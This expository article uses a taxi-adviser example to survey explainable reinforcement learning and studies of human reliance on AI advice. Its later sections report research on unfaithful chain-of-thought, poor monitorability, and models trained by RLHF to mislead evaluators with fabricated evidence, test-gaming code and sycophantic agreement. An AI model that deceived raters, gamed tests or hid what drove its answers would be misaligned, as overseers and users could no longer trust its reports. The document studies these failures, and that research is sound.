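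Running the agent in a simulator would reveal the route, but what happens in the simulation can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded plays. The second agent stopped taking cards too early because it had learned to overestimate the risk of going over 21. Simulating the real game would show the true odds instead of the mistaken estimates that made the agent cautious.

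Their solution is to have the agent update a *belief map* whenever it updates a Q-value during training. The map records how many times the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value. For the station, that is 2 × 10 + 4 × (−1) = 16. The match is exact if the agent stores its values in a table and starts them all at zero, but Yau and colleagues can't guarantee an exact match for neural networks.

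*Temporal reward decomposition*, a method from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), splits the total by time instead. The network predicts each of the next few rewards separately, plus one figure for all later rewards. If it predicts three rewards separately, the station's 16 becomes −1, −1, −1 and 19. A driver who sees those numbers knows that the plan includes an empty first half hour, so the wait doesn't mean the adviser was wrong.

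### What the main methods compute

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. The main methods are used to answer different questions, so an accurate explanation may not be the one the driver needs.

| Method | What it computes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each input influences the output | What in the situation led to this advice? |
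| State importance | The highest Q-value minus the lowest | How much depends on this decision? |
| Summary of behaviour | A few revealing moments from the agent's past runs | How does the agent usually act? |
| Contrast | What would have to change for the agent to choose differently, or how two actions' expected results differ | Why this action and not that one? |
| Decision-tree approximation | A series of simple tests that imitates the agent's choices | What rule does the agent roughly follow? |
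| Reward decomposition | A separate Q-value for each kind of reward | What does each action gain and lose? |

A common way to measure feature importance is to change the input and see how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the output for each and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. The weights estimate how much each feature matters for inputs similar to the original. SHAP, another popular method, estimates how much each feature contributes on average when combined with different sets of the others. If the input is an image, researchers often display the results as a *saliency map*, which highlights the most influential parts.

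A saliency map highlights what mattered to an agent's decision but doesn't explain why. If it highlights a ghost in *Pac-Man*, the agent could be chasing the ghost or running away from it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers' interpretations of such maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the maps are still used mainly for exploration.

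An input can also affect the adviser's forecast without affecting its advice. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore distinguishes an input's influence on the agent's actions, on their results and on the agent's estimate of those results. If rain raised the Q-value of every move by 3 points, it would explain why the adviser expects a good evening, but not why it recommends the station over the hotel.

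State importance is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, so for the taxi's three moves, worth 16, 5 and −6, it is 16 − (−6) = 22. If all the moves had the same Q-value, it would be zero, and the driver's choice wouldn't matter. But a single terrible option can make a decision look more important than it is. With moves worth 16, 15.9 and −6, the importance is still 22, although it hardly matters which of the best two the driver picks. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used this measure for a driving game. For *Pac-Man* they subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which would give 0.1 for the second set of taxi moves.

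The algorithm HIGHLIGHTS summarises an agent's behaviour by picking the moments with the highest state importance from recorded runs. It shows each moment with the steps just before and after it. A driver who watched a taxi adviser handle ten such moments would get an idea of its habits, but wouldn't learn why it recommends the station tonight.

A person receiving advice could ask how it would differ in another situation. The agent might answer, "If the train were cancelled, the advice would be to wait at the hotel". Researchers call the altered situation a *counterfactual state*. A useful one is close to the real situation and could occur, which is hard to achieve when the state is an image. Saulières gives an example from *Ms. Pac-Man* in which the agent moved right. Two methods were used to generate images of states where it would have moved left, and one produced an image with Ms. Pac-Man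 missing. The survey lists only five papers on counterfactual states, compared with 32 on saliency maps.

A decision tree can imitate the agent's network with a series of tests, such as "Is less than an hour of the shift left?" Researchers fit the tree to examples of the agent's choices. The tree can be much simpler than the network, and one in the survey has only 1.1% as many parameters as the agent it imitates. But a tree can give the same advice as the agent for different reasons, so its tests may not explain the agent's choice. Builders can avoid this problem by training a readable policy, such as a tree, and using it to give the advice. Its tests then determine the recommendation, but the tree must perform well enough to replace the network.

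### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition comes closest to the way people weigh up a choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. The total for an action is the sum of its parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c stands for a kind of reward. Suppose an agent in a maze recommends going left, and the rewards are for finding treasure and avoiding danger.

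| | Treasure | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Left minus right | −3 | +5 | +2 |

The totals show that left is better by 2, but not that going left saves 5 points in danger and gives up 3 in treasure. Seeing these parts gives a person a good reason to disagree. Someone who minds danger only half as much as the designers did would score left at 5.5 and right at 6, and would go right if the later moves stayed the same.

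An agent with ten kinds of reward would produce a long list of differences. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to what they call a *minimal sufficient explanation*:

1. Add up everything that counts against the recommended action.
2. List its advantages, starting with the largest, and stop once they outweigh that sum.
3. Add the fewest disadvantages that show why every advantage on the list is needed.

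Suppose going left is also 1 point better on fuel and 0.5 better on time. Its 5-point advantage on danger already outweighs its 3-point disadvantage on treasure, so the explanation leaves out fuel and time and becomes "left is safer, although it brings less treasure".

The method can only give reasons that the designers built into the reward. In the taxi example, the station scores 20 for fares and −4 for empty steps, while the hotel scores 10 and −5. The driver learns from this that the station is better, but not that a train is coming, because trains are not a kind of reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits Q-values by both kind of reward and time, which would at least show the driver when to expect the fares.

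The parts also have to be based on the same future behavior. HRA, a training method that other researchers developed to speed up learning, calculates each part as if the agent would later pursue only that kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid with cliffs, gold and a treasure chest that ends the game. When the agent stood right below the chest, it walked into a wall repeatedly until the game ended. The treasure value for hitting the wall was based on the agent taking the chest next, while the gold value was based on it going for the gold. Together, these values made hitting the wall look better than opening the chest, so the agent took neither the chest nor the gold.

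Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total, a⁺, then moves every part towards

r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of that kind for this step. All the parts now assume the same next action. For agents that store their values in a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy.

The HRA agent shows that a justification can be faithful to how the agent chose and still be wrong about what will happen. A chart of the agent's separate Q-values would accurately show the numbers behind its choice, but a person who read the chart as a forecast would wrongly expect the agent to get gold and treasure.

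Experiments suggest that such charts help people understand an agent, though sometimes only when combined with other explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Only those who saw both saliency maps and reward bars understood it significantly better than those who saw neither.

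Septon and colleagues asked people to work out the priorities of several agents in a driving game and in *Pac-Man*. One driving agent was rewarded most for speeding up and another for keeping to the right-hand lane. Reward bars helped in both games, but HIGHLIGHTS helped only in *Pac-Man*. Combining the two helped people distinguish agents whose priorities differed only slightly. But the study used agents trained with HRA, and recognising an agent's priorities is easier than predicting what it will do. The results don't show that a driver could rely on the bars to know what to expect over the next hour.

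### Explaining the taxi's advice

ADESSE, the system that Schleibaum and colleagues built for their taxi adviser, combines several of these methods. The adviser has two networks, one that predicts passenger requests and one that recommends a move. ADESSE's explanation has three parts:

- **Prediction features:** a short list, ranked with SHAP, of the inputs that contributed most to the predicted number of requests in a cell. These can include recent requests, the hour and the weather. The driver can call up the list for his current location, the recommended one and the next few cells on the route.
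- **A map of indices:** a colour for each cell of the city, based on predicted requests and available taxis.
- **Arrows:** the move that the policy would recommend from each cell, in a darker shade where state importance is higher.

The index for a cell is

0.75 × (requests ÷ available taxis) + 0.25 × (requests ÷ average requests per cell)

A cell with six predicted requests and three available taxis, in a city that averages two requests per cell, scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. If the cell has no available taxis, the formula would divide by zero, so Schleibaum and colleagues set the index to 0. Their map shows 0 as the darkest red, so a cell with six predicted requests and no competing taxis would look as unpromising as a cell with no requests.

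This doesn't affect the advice, because the policy never uses the index. The designers chose the formula to summarise the policy's inputs for people, so the map doesn't show how the policy weighs those inputs. A driver can't learn from the map why the adviser is sending him to a dark red cell.

The arrows come from the policy, but they are easy to misread. To draw them, ADESSE moves an imaginary taxi to each cell, leaves everything else unchanged and looks up the best move. The forecast covers only the next ten minutes. An arrow three moves along the route therefore shows what the adviser would recommend if the taxi were there now, not what it will recommend in half an hour, when the train may have changed the forecast. The shading is relative, so the cell where the decision matters most always gets the darkest arrow, even when no decision matters much.

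To test the explanations, Schleibaum and colleagues recruited 28 people to play the taxi game. Each played twelve steps with explanations from ADESSE and twelve with explanations from LIME. Half started with ADESSE and half with LIME. LIME treated the two networks as a single system and produced five saliency maps at every step.

| Average result | ADESSE | LIME | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose an action | 38.78 | 52.82 | 0.0070 |
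| Total reward | 98.18 | 90.18 | 0.0796 |

The times are presumably in seconds, though the paper gives no unit. Participants also rated ADESSE significantly higher on all seven statements about the explanations, including that they were satisfying, complete and helpful for understanding how the system computed its advice.

The difference in reward missed the study's significance threshold of 0.05, and the paper says the data only "partially supports" the hypothesis of a higher reward. The abstract is worded less carefully. Its list of results opens with "significantly" and includes the higher reward alongside greater satisfaction and faster choices, so a reader could easily take all three to be significant.

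No one played without explanations, so the study can't show whether ADESSE made people faster or better than the advice alone would have, or whether five saliency maps per step hindered them. The researchers recorded how often participants followed the advice but don't report the figures, so it's unclear whether the higher scores came from following the adviser more often or from choosing better when to ignore it. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the adviser, and a participant could have been satisfied with the map without noticing what dark red can mean.

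### Reasons in words

Retzlaff and colleagues recommend that explanations for people using a finished system be fast, clear and concise. A one-sentence explanation can meet all three criteria, while a map with 400 arrows takes more time to study than a driver in traffic is likely to have.

The safest way to produce a justification is to insert calculated numbers into prepared wording. Saulières describes systems that compute the probability of reaching certain kinds of states and report it this way. For a taxi driver, the result might be "Going to the station gives you an 80% chance of a fare within the hour". The number may be wrong, but someone can check the calculation.

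A separate language model could write more natural reasons. In the simplest design, the policy chooses an action, and the language model then receives the situation and the action. It writes an explanation like those that people gave for similar moves in its training examples. It has no access to the Q-values, and its training doesn't compare its reasons with the policy's calculations. So it may give a reason that the policy can't have used, such as clear roads, and it would write the same sentence if the policy had picked the station at random.

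Builders can connect an agent's explanation more closely to its decision. In one design that Saulières describes, the agent's attention mechanism selects the important features of an image, and a text generator writes the explanation from those features. The explanation is then based on features the agent used, though it can still misdescribe how the agent used them.

When a language model is the adviser, the reasons it gives can also leave out what decided its answer. To test for this, researchers sometimes add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

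*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews these tests. One of them covered QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which are *reasoning models*, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. However, the test used only one set of multiple-choice questions, and only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The three models date from around the beginning of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

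Another kind of test changes the reasoning to see whether the answer changes too. In an earlier study of Claude models, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. The review also reports evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Models can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. In the taxi example, a researcher would ask "Is the station a better choice than the hotel?" and then separately "Is the hotel a better choice than the station?" A model that answers yes both times, with a sensible argument for each, can't have based both answers on a consistent comparison. The study found that models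 trained to think before answering were generally more faithful than others, but "still not entirely faithful".

Despite these results, written reasoning may reveal much of what influenced an answer. But reasoning that passes a faithfulness test can still have important gaps. *Lie to Me* describes work on *monitorability*, which is how well someone can follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. In that work, some models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors, and the problem varied sharply between model families.

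The person receiving the advice may also see less than the researchers do. Many systems separate the model's thinking from the answer shown to the user, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the thinking may be more faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the divergence between the two. If a model mentions a hint in its thinking but not in its answer, a driver who reads only the answer gets an incomplete reason.

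Hint tests work because the researchers plant an influence and know to look for it in the agent's reasons. With real advice, nobody knows in advance which influence to look for, but a driver can test for one he suspects. He can say that he likes the station and ask where to go, then ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the station. Answers also vary by chance, so he should repeat both versions a few times. If the advice changes with his stated preference and the agent never mentions that preference, its reasons omit something that influenced the answer.

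## Do justifications lead to better decisions?

A driver who hears why the adviser prefers the station may like the explanation, trust the adviser more, follow its advice more often, or choose better. Researchers measure all four outcomes, and readers can easily mistake a gain in one for a gain in another. Users of ADESSE, for example, were more satisfied with its explanations than with LIME's but did not earn significantly more reward.

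| Outcome | Usual measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation | Whether the person understood it |
| Trust | Ratings of the adviser | Whether the person acts on the advice |
| Compliance | Share of recommendations the person follows | Whether those recommendations were right |
| Correct decisions | Share of choices that are right, or reward earned | Whether the person judged well or just followed a good adviser |

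The distinction also matters to anyone who trains explanations by RL on people's decisions, because they have to choose which outcome to reward.

### The scouting robot

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) first reported the experiment with the clearest positive result for an adviser trained by RL. Participants searched 45 simulated locations with a robot that entered each one first. The robot checked for danger with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear gave full protection, and anyone who entered a dangerous location without it died in the simulation. The incentives rewarded speed as well as survival, and participants could ignore the recommendation.

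Each participant worked with one of three robots. One gave only its assessment. Another also explained its decision, for example by reporting that its sensors had detected traces of dangerous chemicals. The third explained its decision and what it had learned from earlier results. After misjudging an unemployment office, it might report that it had updated its model but would still give the same recommendation for the same readings.

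Both kinds of explanation came from a decision tree that represented the robot's current policy. The path through the tree gave the reason for the decision, and changes to the tree showed what the robot had learned.

A later summary in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that people who received both explanations followed the robot significantly more often than either of the other groups and made significantly more correct decisions. The extra compliance was mainly with advice to leave the gear off. The summary gives no effect sizes.

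People can make more correct decisions without using better judgement. Suppose the robot is right at 36 of the 45 locations (an invented figure). Someone who follows 70% of its recommendations at random makes about 28 correct choices, and someone who follows 90% at random makes about 33. An explanation could therefore raise both compliance and correct decisions just by making people more obedient. To rule this out, researchers would have to report compliance with right and wrong advice separately.

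An earlier experiment with a similar robot, which planned with a fixed model instead of learning by RL, gives some reason to think explanations can improve judgement. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and was right 80% of the time. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions. Some of these explanations included what each sensor had detected, which could have helped people work out which sensor to doubt.

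### Trust is a poor substitute for behaviour

The researchers scripted the scouting robots' recommendations in advance, so participants with the same robot received the same advice. Their opinions of the robot still varied with their own results. Among the 159 participants analyzed from the RL experiment, each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating for the robot about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for how often people followed its advice.

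Gurney and colleagues conclude that people's own success influenced their view of the robot. But among people who follow the same number of recommendations, those who make more correct choices are better at telling good advice from bad, so they may also have understood the robot better. The analysis is correlational and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

General attitudes to trust predict compliance poorly as well. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) compared two predictors of compliance with a robot's advice: a questionnaire on people's disposition to trust and their response to the robot's first recommendation. In two of three experiments, the questionnaire did not significantly predict later compliance. In the third, a mission with 45 buildings, people who scored one point higher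 complied about 5% less. People who followed the first recommendation complied nearly 12% more over the rest of the mission.

The questionnaire was designed for online shopping and measures how readily someone trusts others in general, not how much they trust a particular robot after working with it. The result therefore does not show that trust in the robot is irrelevant. The result does suggest that an adviser could estimate adherence better by observing people's behavior than by asking them about themselves beforehand.

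### Has the agent improved?

People sometimes have to judge a whole policy instead of a single recommendation. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked whether people can tell if an agent has improved after they correct it. The agent moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and every step. Participants watched it, marked actions they would have changed, and then received an updated agent.

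The researchers had trained six policies with different priorities, and the program selected a nearby policy that agreed best with the participant's corrections so far. The agent did not learn from the corrections itself. Selecting policies this way sometimes made the agent worse, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

Of 308 people recruited, 280 remained in the analysis. They went through five rounds of corrections in one of four groups:

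- **No demonstration** (69 people): a notice that the agent had changed, with no choice about accepting the update.
- **Same board** (62): both policies side by side on the board where the person had made corrections.
- **Random board** (76): both policies on a board drawn at random from 18.
- **Salient contrast** (73): both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

People in the last three groups could keep the old policy or accept the new one. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across all 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, the salient-contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the same-board group 42.0%. The same-board group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a policy selected to match corrections on one board can look better on that board but be worse on others.

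The same-board demonstration worked better for judging performance on the original board. When the update was an improvement, participants who saw it chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the salient contrast.

The same-board group was much worse than the salient-contrast group at spotting harmful updates, but the groups' satisfaction with their explanations did not differ significantly (4.98 versus 4.90 out of 7). The same-board group also felt more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

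At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. Those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves, but only in the salient-contrast group. This is evidence that trust in that group was well placed, which an average trust rating would not have shown.

Two features of the study weaken the result. The test statistics for overall accuracy are too large for an analysis with one result per participant, so Solomon and colleagues evidently treated each round as a separate result. Rounds played by the same person are not independent, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The system also had the exact scoring rule and used it to find the most revealing board. An agent that needs human feedback because nobody can specify what people want would not have such a rule.

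### A teammate that announces its plans

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) studied an agent that cooked alongside people in the video game *Overcooked*. One part of its policy, the manager, chose among twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carried out the movements. The agent's explanations came directly from the manager's choices, so they didn't require training a separate system.

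In early tests, the agent overwhelmed people by announcing every choice. The researchers therefore spaced announcements at least six seconds apart and limited them to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person blocked the agent's way. They assigned 38 people to three groups: 14 received no explanations, 14 received text and 10 received speech with the same wording. Each person played four 80-second sessions.

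| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement per session, in points | 5.39 | 8.00 | 11.20 |

These differences were not significant (p = 0.236). Game scores averaged 125 without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.136). Text and speech produced similar scores. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may have needed little help.

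The agent was a teammate, not an adviser, and it announced what it was about to do rather than why people should act differently. The manager sometimes changed its decision halfway through a subtask, so an announcement that was faithful when made no longer matched what people then saw, a problem that would apply to advice too.

### Liking an explanation and using it

Faithful explanations with the same content can also differ in how much they help. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) explained the policy of a simulated self-driving car to 231 people. The policy was a decision tree, and they presented it as a tree, a computer program or one of two text versions. Participants predicted the car's next actions before and after seeing the explanation. They rated text as more usable than the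 tree, but the tree improved their predictions significantly more.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) directly tested how people decide whether to follow advice, rather than how well they predict a car's behaviour. At Georgia Tech, 286 participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Seven groups saw different types of explanation, including decision trees, similar past cases, probabilities and counterfactuals, and an eighth saw none. Researchers wrote the explanations by hand. When a suggestion was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

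The groups did not differ significantly in trust, compliance, accuracy or time taken, but they rated the agent differently on a 30-item survey of explainability with a maximum score of 210. Ratings averaged 177 with counterfactual explanations, 145 with probabilities and 158 with no explanation, so people can evidently rate an agent fairly high for explainability even when it explains nothing.

Across all participants, explainability ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so doing well may have led them to give higher ratings. The correlation with accuracy therefore may not mean that clear explanations improved decisions.

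The differences between groups were not significant, but each group had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed an effect of explanations. The researchers also told participants that a different agent was advising them on every question, which meant they could not learn one agent's strengths and weaknesses, as a taxi driver could over many shifts.

### When explanations make people too agreeable

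Earlier studies had found that explanations improved joint decisions when the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. With such an AI, persuading people to agree more often is enough to raise their score, as in the example of the scouting robot. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised.

Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. With AI advice, they did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their performance further, because it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Researchers who measured only how often people followed the advice could have counted this as a success.

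One response is cognitive forcing, which the exercise task used in a mild form by offering help on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, and people with a high need for cognition benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the designs that best protected its users from wrong advice.

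### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for these disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier than working out the answer unaided, and if being right is worth the effort of checking.

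In a simplified version of the choice, with invented numbers, the advice is right 80% of the time. Checking it or deciding unaided always gives the right answer but takes some effort, measured in the same points as the reward.

| What the person does | Effort | Net result if a right answer earns 10 | Net result if it earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Decide unaided | 4 | 6 | 16 |
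| Check using a difficult explanation | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Check using an easy explanation | 1 | 9 | 19 |

When a right answer earns 10 points, the difficult explanation makes checking cheaper than deciding unaided, but accepting the advice is still the best choice. Checking beats accepting only if

effort < (1 − p) · B

where p is the probability that the advice is right and B is the value of a right answer. Here the limit is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of effort. Doubling the reward raises it to 4, so even the difficult explanation becomes worth using.

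Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected overreliance. A maze suits the theory because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall.

The theory fits the results of the policy-update study, although the study wasn't designed to test it. Without help, people would have to watch both agents on many boards to find a harmful update. The salient-contrast demonstration showed them the most revealing comparison on one screen. But the same-board demonstration was just as easy to watch, and people who saw it did worse than chance at spotting harmful updates. So the evidence has to be relevant to the decision as well as easy to check.

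The Georgia Tech result is also compatible with the theory. Checking an argument about an imaginary person's likely preferences takes much the same reasoning as answering the question, so the explanation saves little effort. However, the study found no significant differences, which is weak support for any theory.

In Bansal's results, people accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. The difficulty of checking explanations cannot account for this alone, because people should ignore an explanation that is too hard to check and accept wrong advice as often as they would without one. The explanations must also have persuaded them, as true but irrelevant remarks may have done in the exercise experiments. Checking that a statement is true does not help if the statement does not support the recommendation.

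Cognitive forcing also fits the theory, because a person who has already worked out an answer needs little extra effort to compare it with the advice.

Before setting off, the taxi driver cannot check a forecast of three empty steps followed by two fares, but can easily check "A train arrives at the station in half an hour" against a timetable. That check is useful only if the adviser used the train in its calculation. The scouting robot's account of its learning may have helped in a similar way, by telling people which readings had misled it and whether it would make the same recommendation again, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

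### Explanations from language models

Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce, and recent experiments have found much the same problem as Bansal did. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how 308 people used a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

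Both exceptions could be explained by how much effort it takes to check an answer. Readers can spot a contradiction in the explanation itself, and a source gives them somewhere to look. A fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer offers neither kind of help.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's confidence helped people tell which answers were likely to be right.

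These experiments used questions whose answers researchers could mark right or wrong. A driver who asks a language model where to work tonight can check a train time it cites, but not its claim that he will earn more at the station than at the hotel. If the model gives correct times and street names alongside that claim, he may check those and then accept the claim as well.

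## How can reinforcement learning produce misleading advice?

If the driver checks only the train times and accepts the claim about earnings, he approves the answer without knowing whether it is right. RLHF trains language models on this kind of approval. Raters can mark an answer down for a mistake only if they notice it, so an answer with an unnoticed mistake earns as much reward as a correct one.

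Suppose a model has a best guess about where the driver should work tonight, and the guess has a 40% chance of being right. The model can state the guess confidently or admit that it doesn't know. Raters give 0.9 to an answer that seems right, 0.1 to an answer in which they detect an error, and 0.5 to an admission of uncertainty. They detect half of the errors. (The numbers are invented.)

| Confident answer | Cases out of 100 | Reward if people rate it at once | Reward if people rate it after the shift |
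|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with an obvious error | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with a hidden error | 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.42 |

When people rate an answer immediately, a confident answer scores 0.66 and one that admits uncertainty scores 0.5, so training teaches the model to sound sure. After the shift, the driver knows how the evening went and can see every error. The confident answer then scores 0.42, less than the one that admits uncertainty. This is the idea behind training on hindsight, as in *RLHS* (2025).

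The average reward for a confident answer is

0.9 − 0.8 · (1 − p) · d

where p is the probability that the answer is right and d is the share of errors that raters detect. With p at 40%, raters would have to detect more than five-sixths of the errors before admitting uncertainty paid better.

Training can raise this reward by making the model more accurate or by making its errors harder to detect. If the model becomes right 60% of the time instead of 40%, the average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.74. If accuracy stays at 40% but raters detect a third of the errors instead of half, the average also rises to 0.74. Because the reward is the same in both cases, RL can produce a misleading adviser even though nobody wanted one.

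### Wrong answers that became harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration with real people, using two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For reading, the reward came from one of two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

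People then judged answers from before and after the RL training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
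| Wrong answers that people approved, before RL | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after RL | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

The paper reports that false approvals rose by "24.1%" in the reading task and "18.3%" in programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increases.

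Training also raised approval of all answers, right and wrong, by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the formula, d fell and p stayed nearly the same.

People were no less careful with the trained models. They used the full three minutes allowed for reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). But the trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few tests people thought of. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed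 the evaluator's first test.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passage. Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward only by sounding correct.

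Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward and with Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. They gave the full story to both Llama 3.1 and the reward model, and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the text as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

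They tested one of the three setups and recruited no human judges, so their result does not show whether people would approve more of the wrong answers that remained. For programming, they found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the training. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often lack information too, but the paper doesn't mention this.

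The original experiment therefore still shows that RL can make wrong answers more convincing to people who are trying to catch them, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when a model has the information it needs. Some advice, though, depends on information that nobody has. Neither the model nor a rater can look up what the driver would earn at the station tonight, so such questions are more like the cut-off passages than the full ones.

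### Agreement that earns approval

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the person. If the driver writes "The market should be busy tonight, shouldn't it?", the answer "Yes, good choice" may please him more than a reminder that the market has closed. Researchers call this agreement at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*.

The bias toward agreeing with users starts in the preference data. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model on those preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

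Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight bias among raters turns into a stronger one in the model. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, training reweights the answers that the original model would have given:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β · r)

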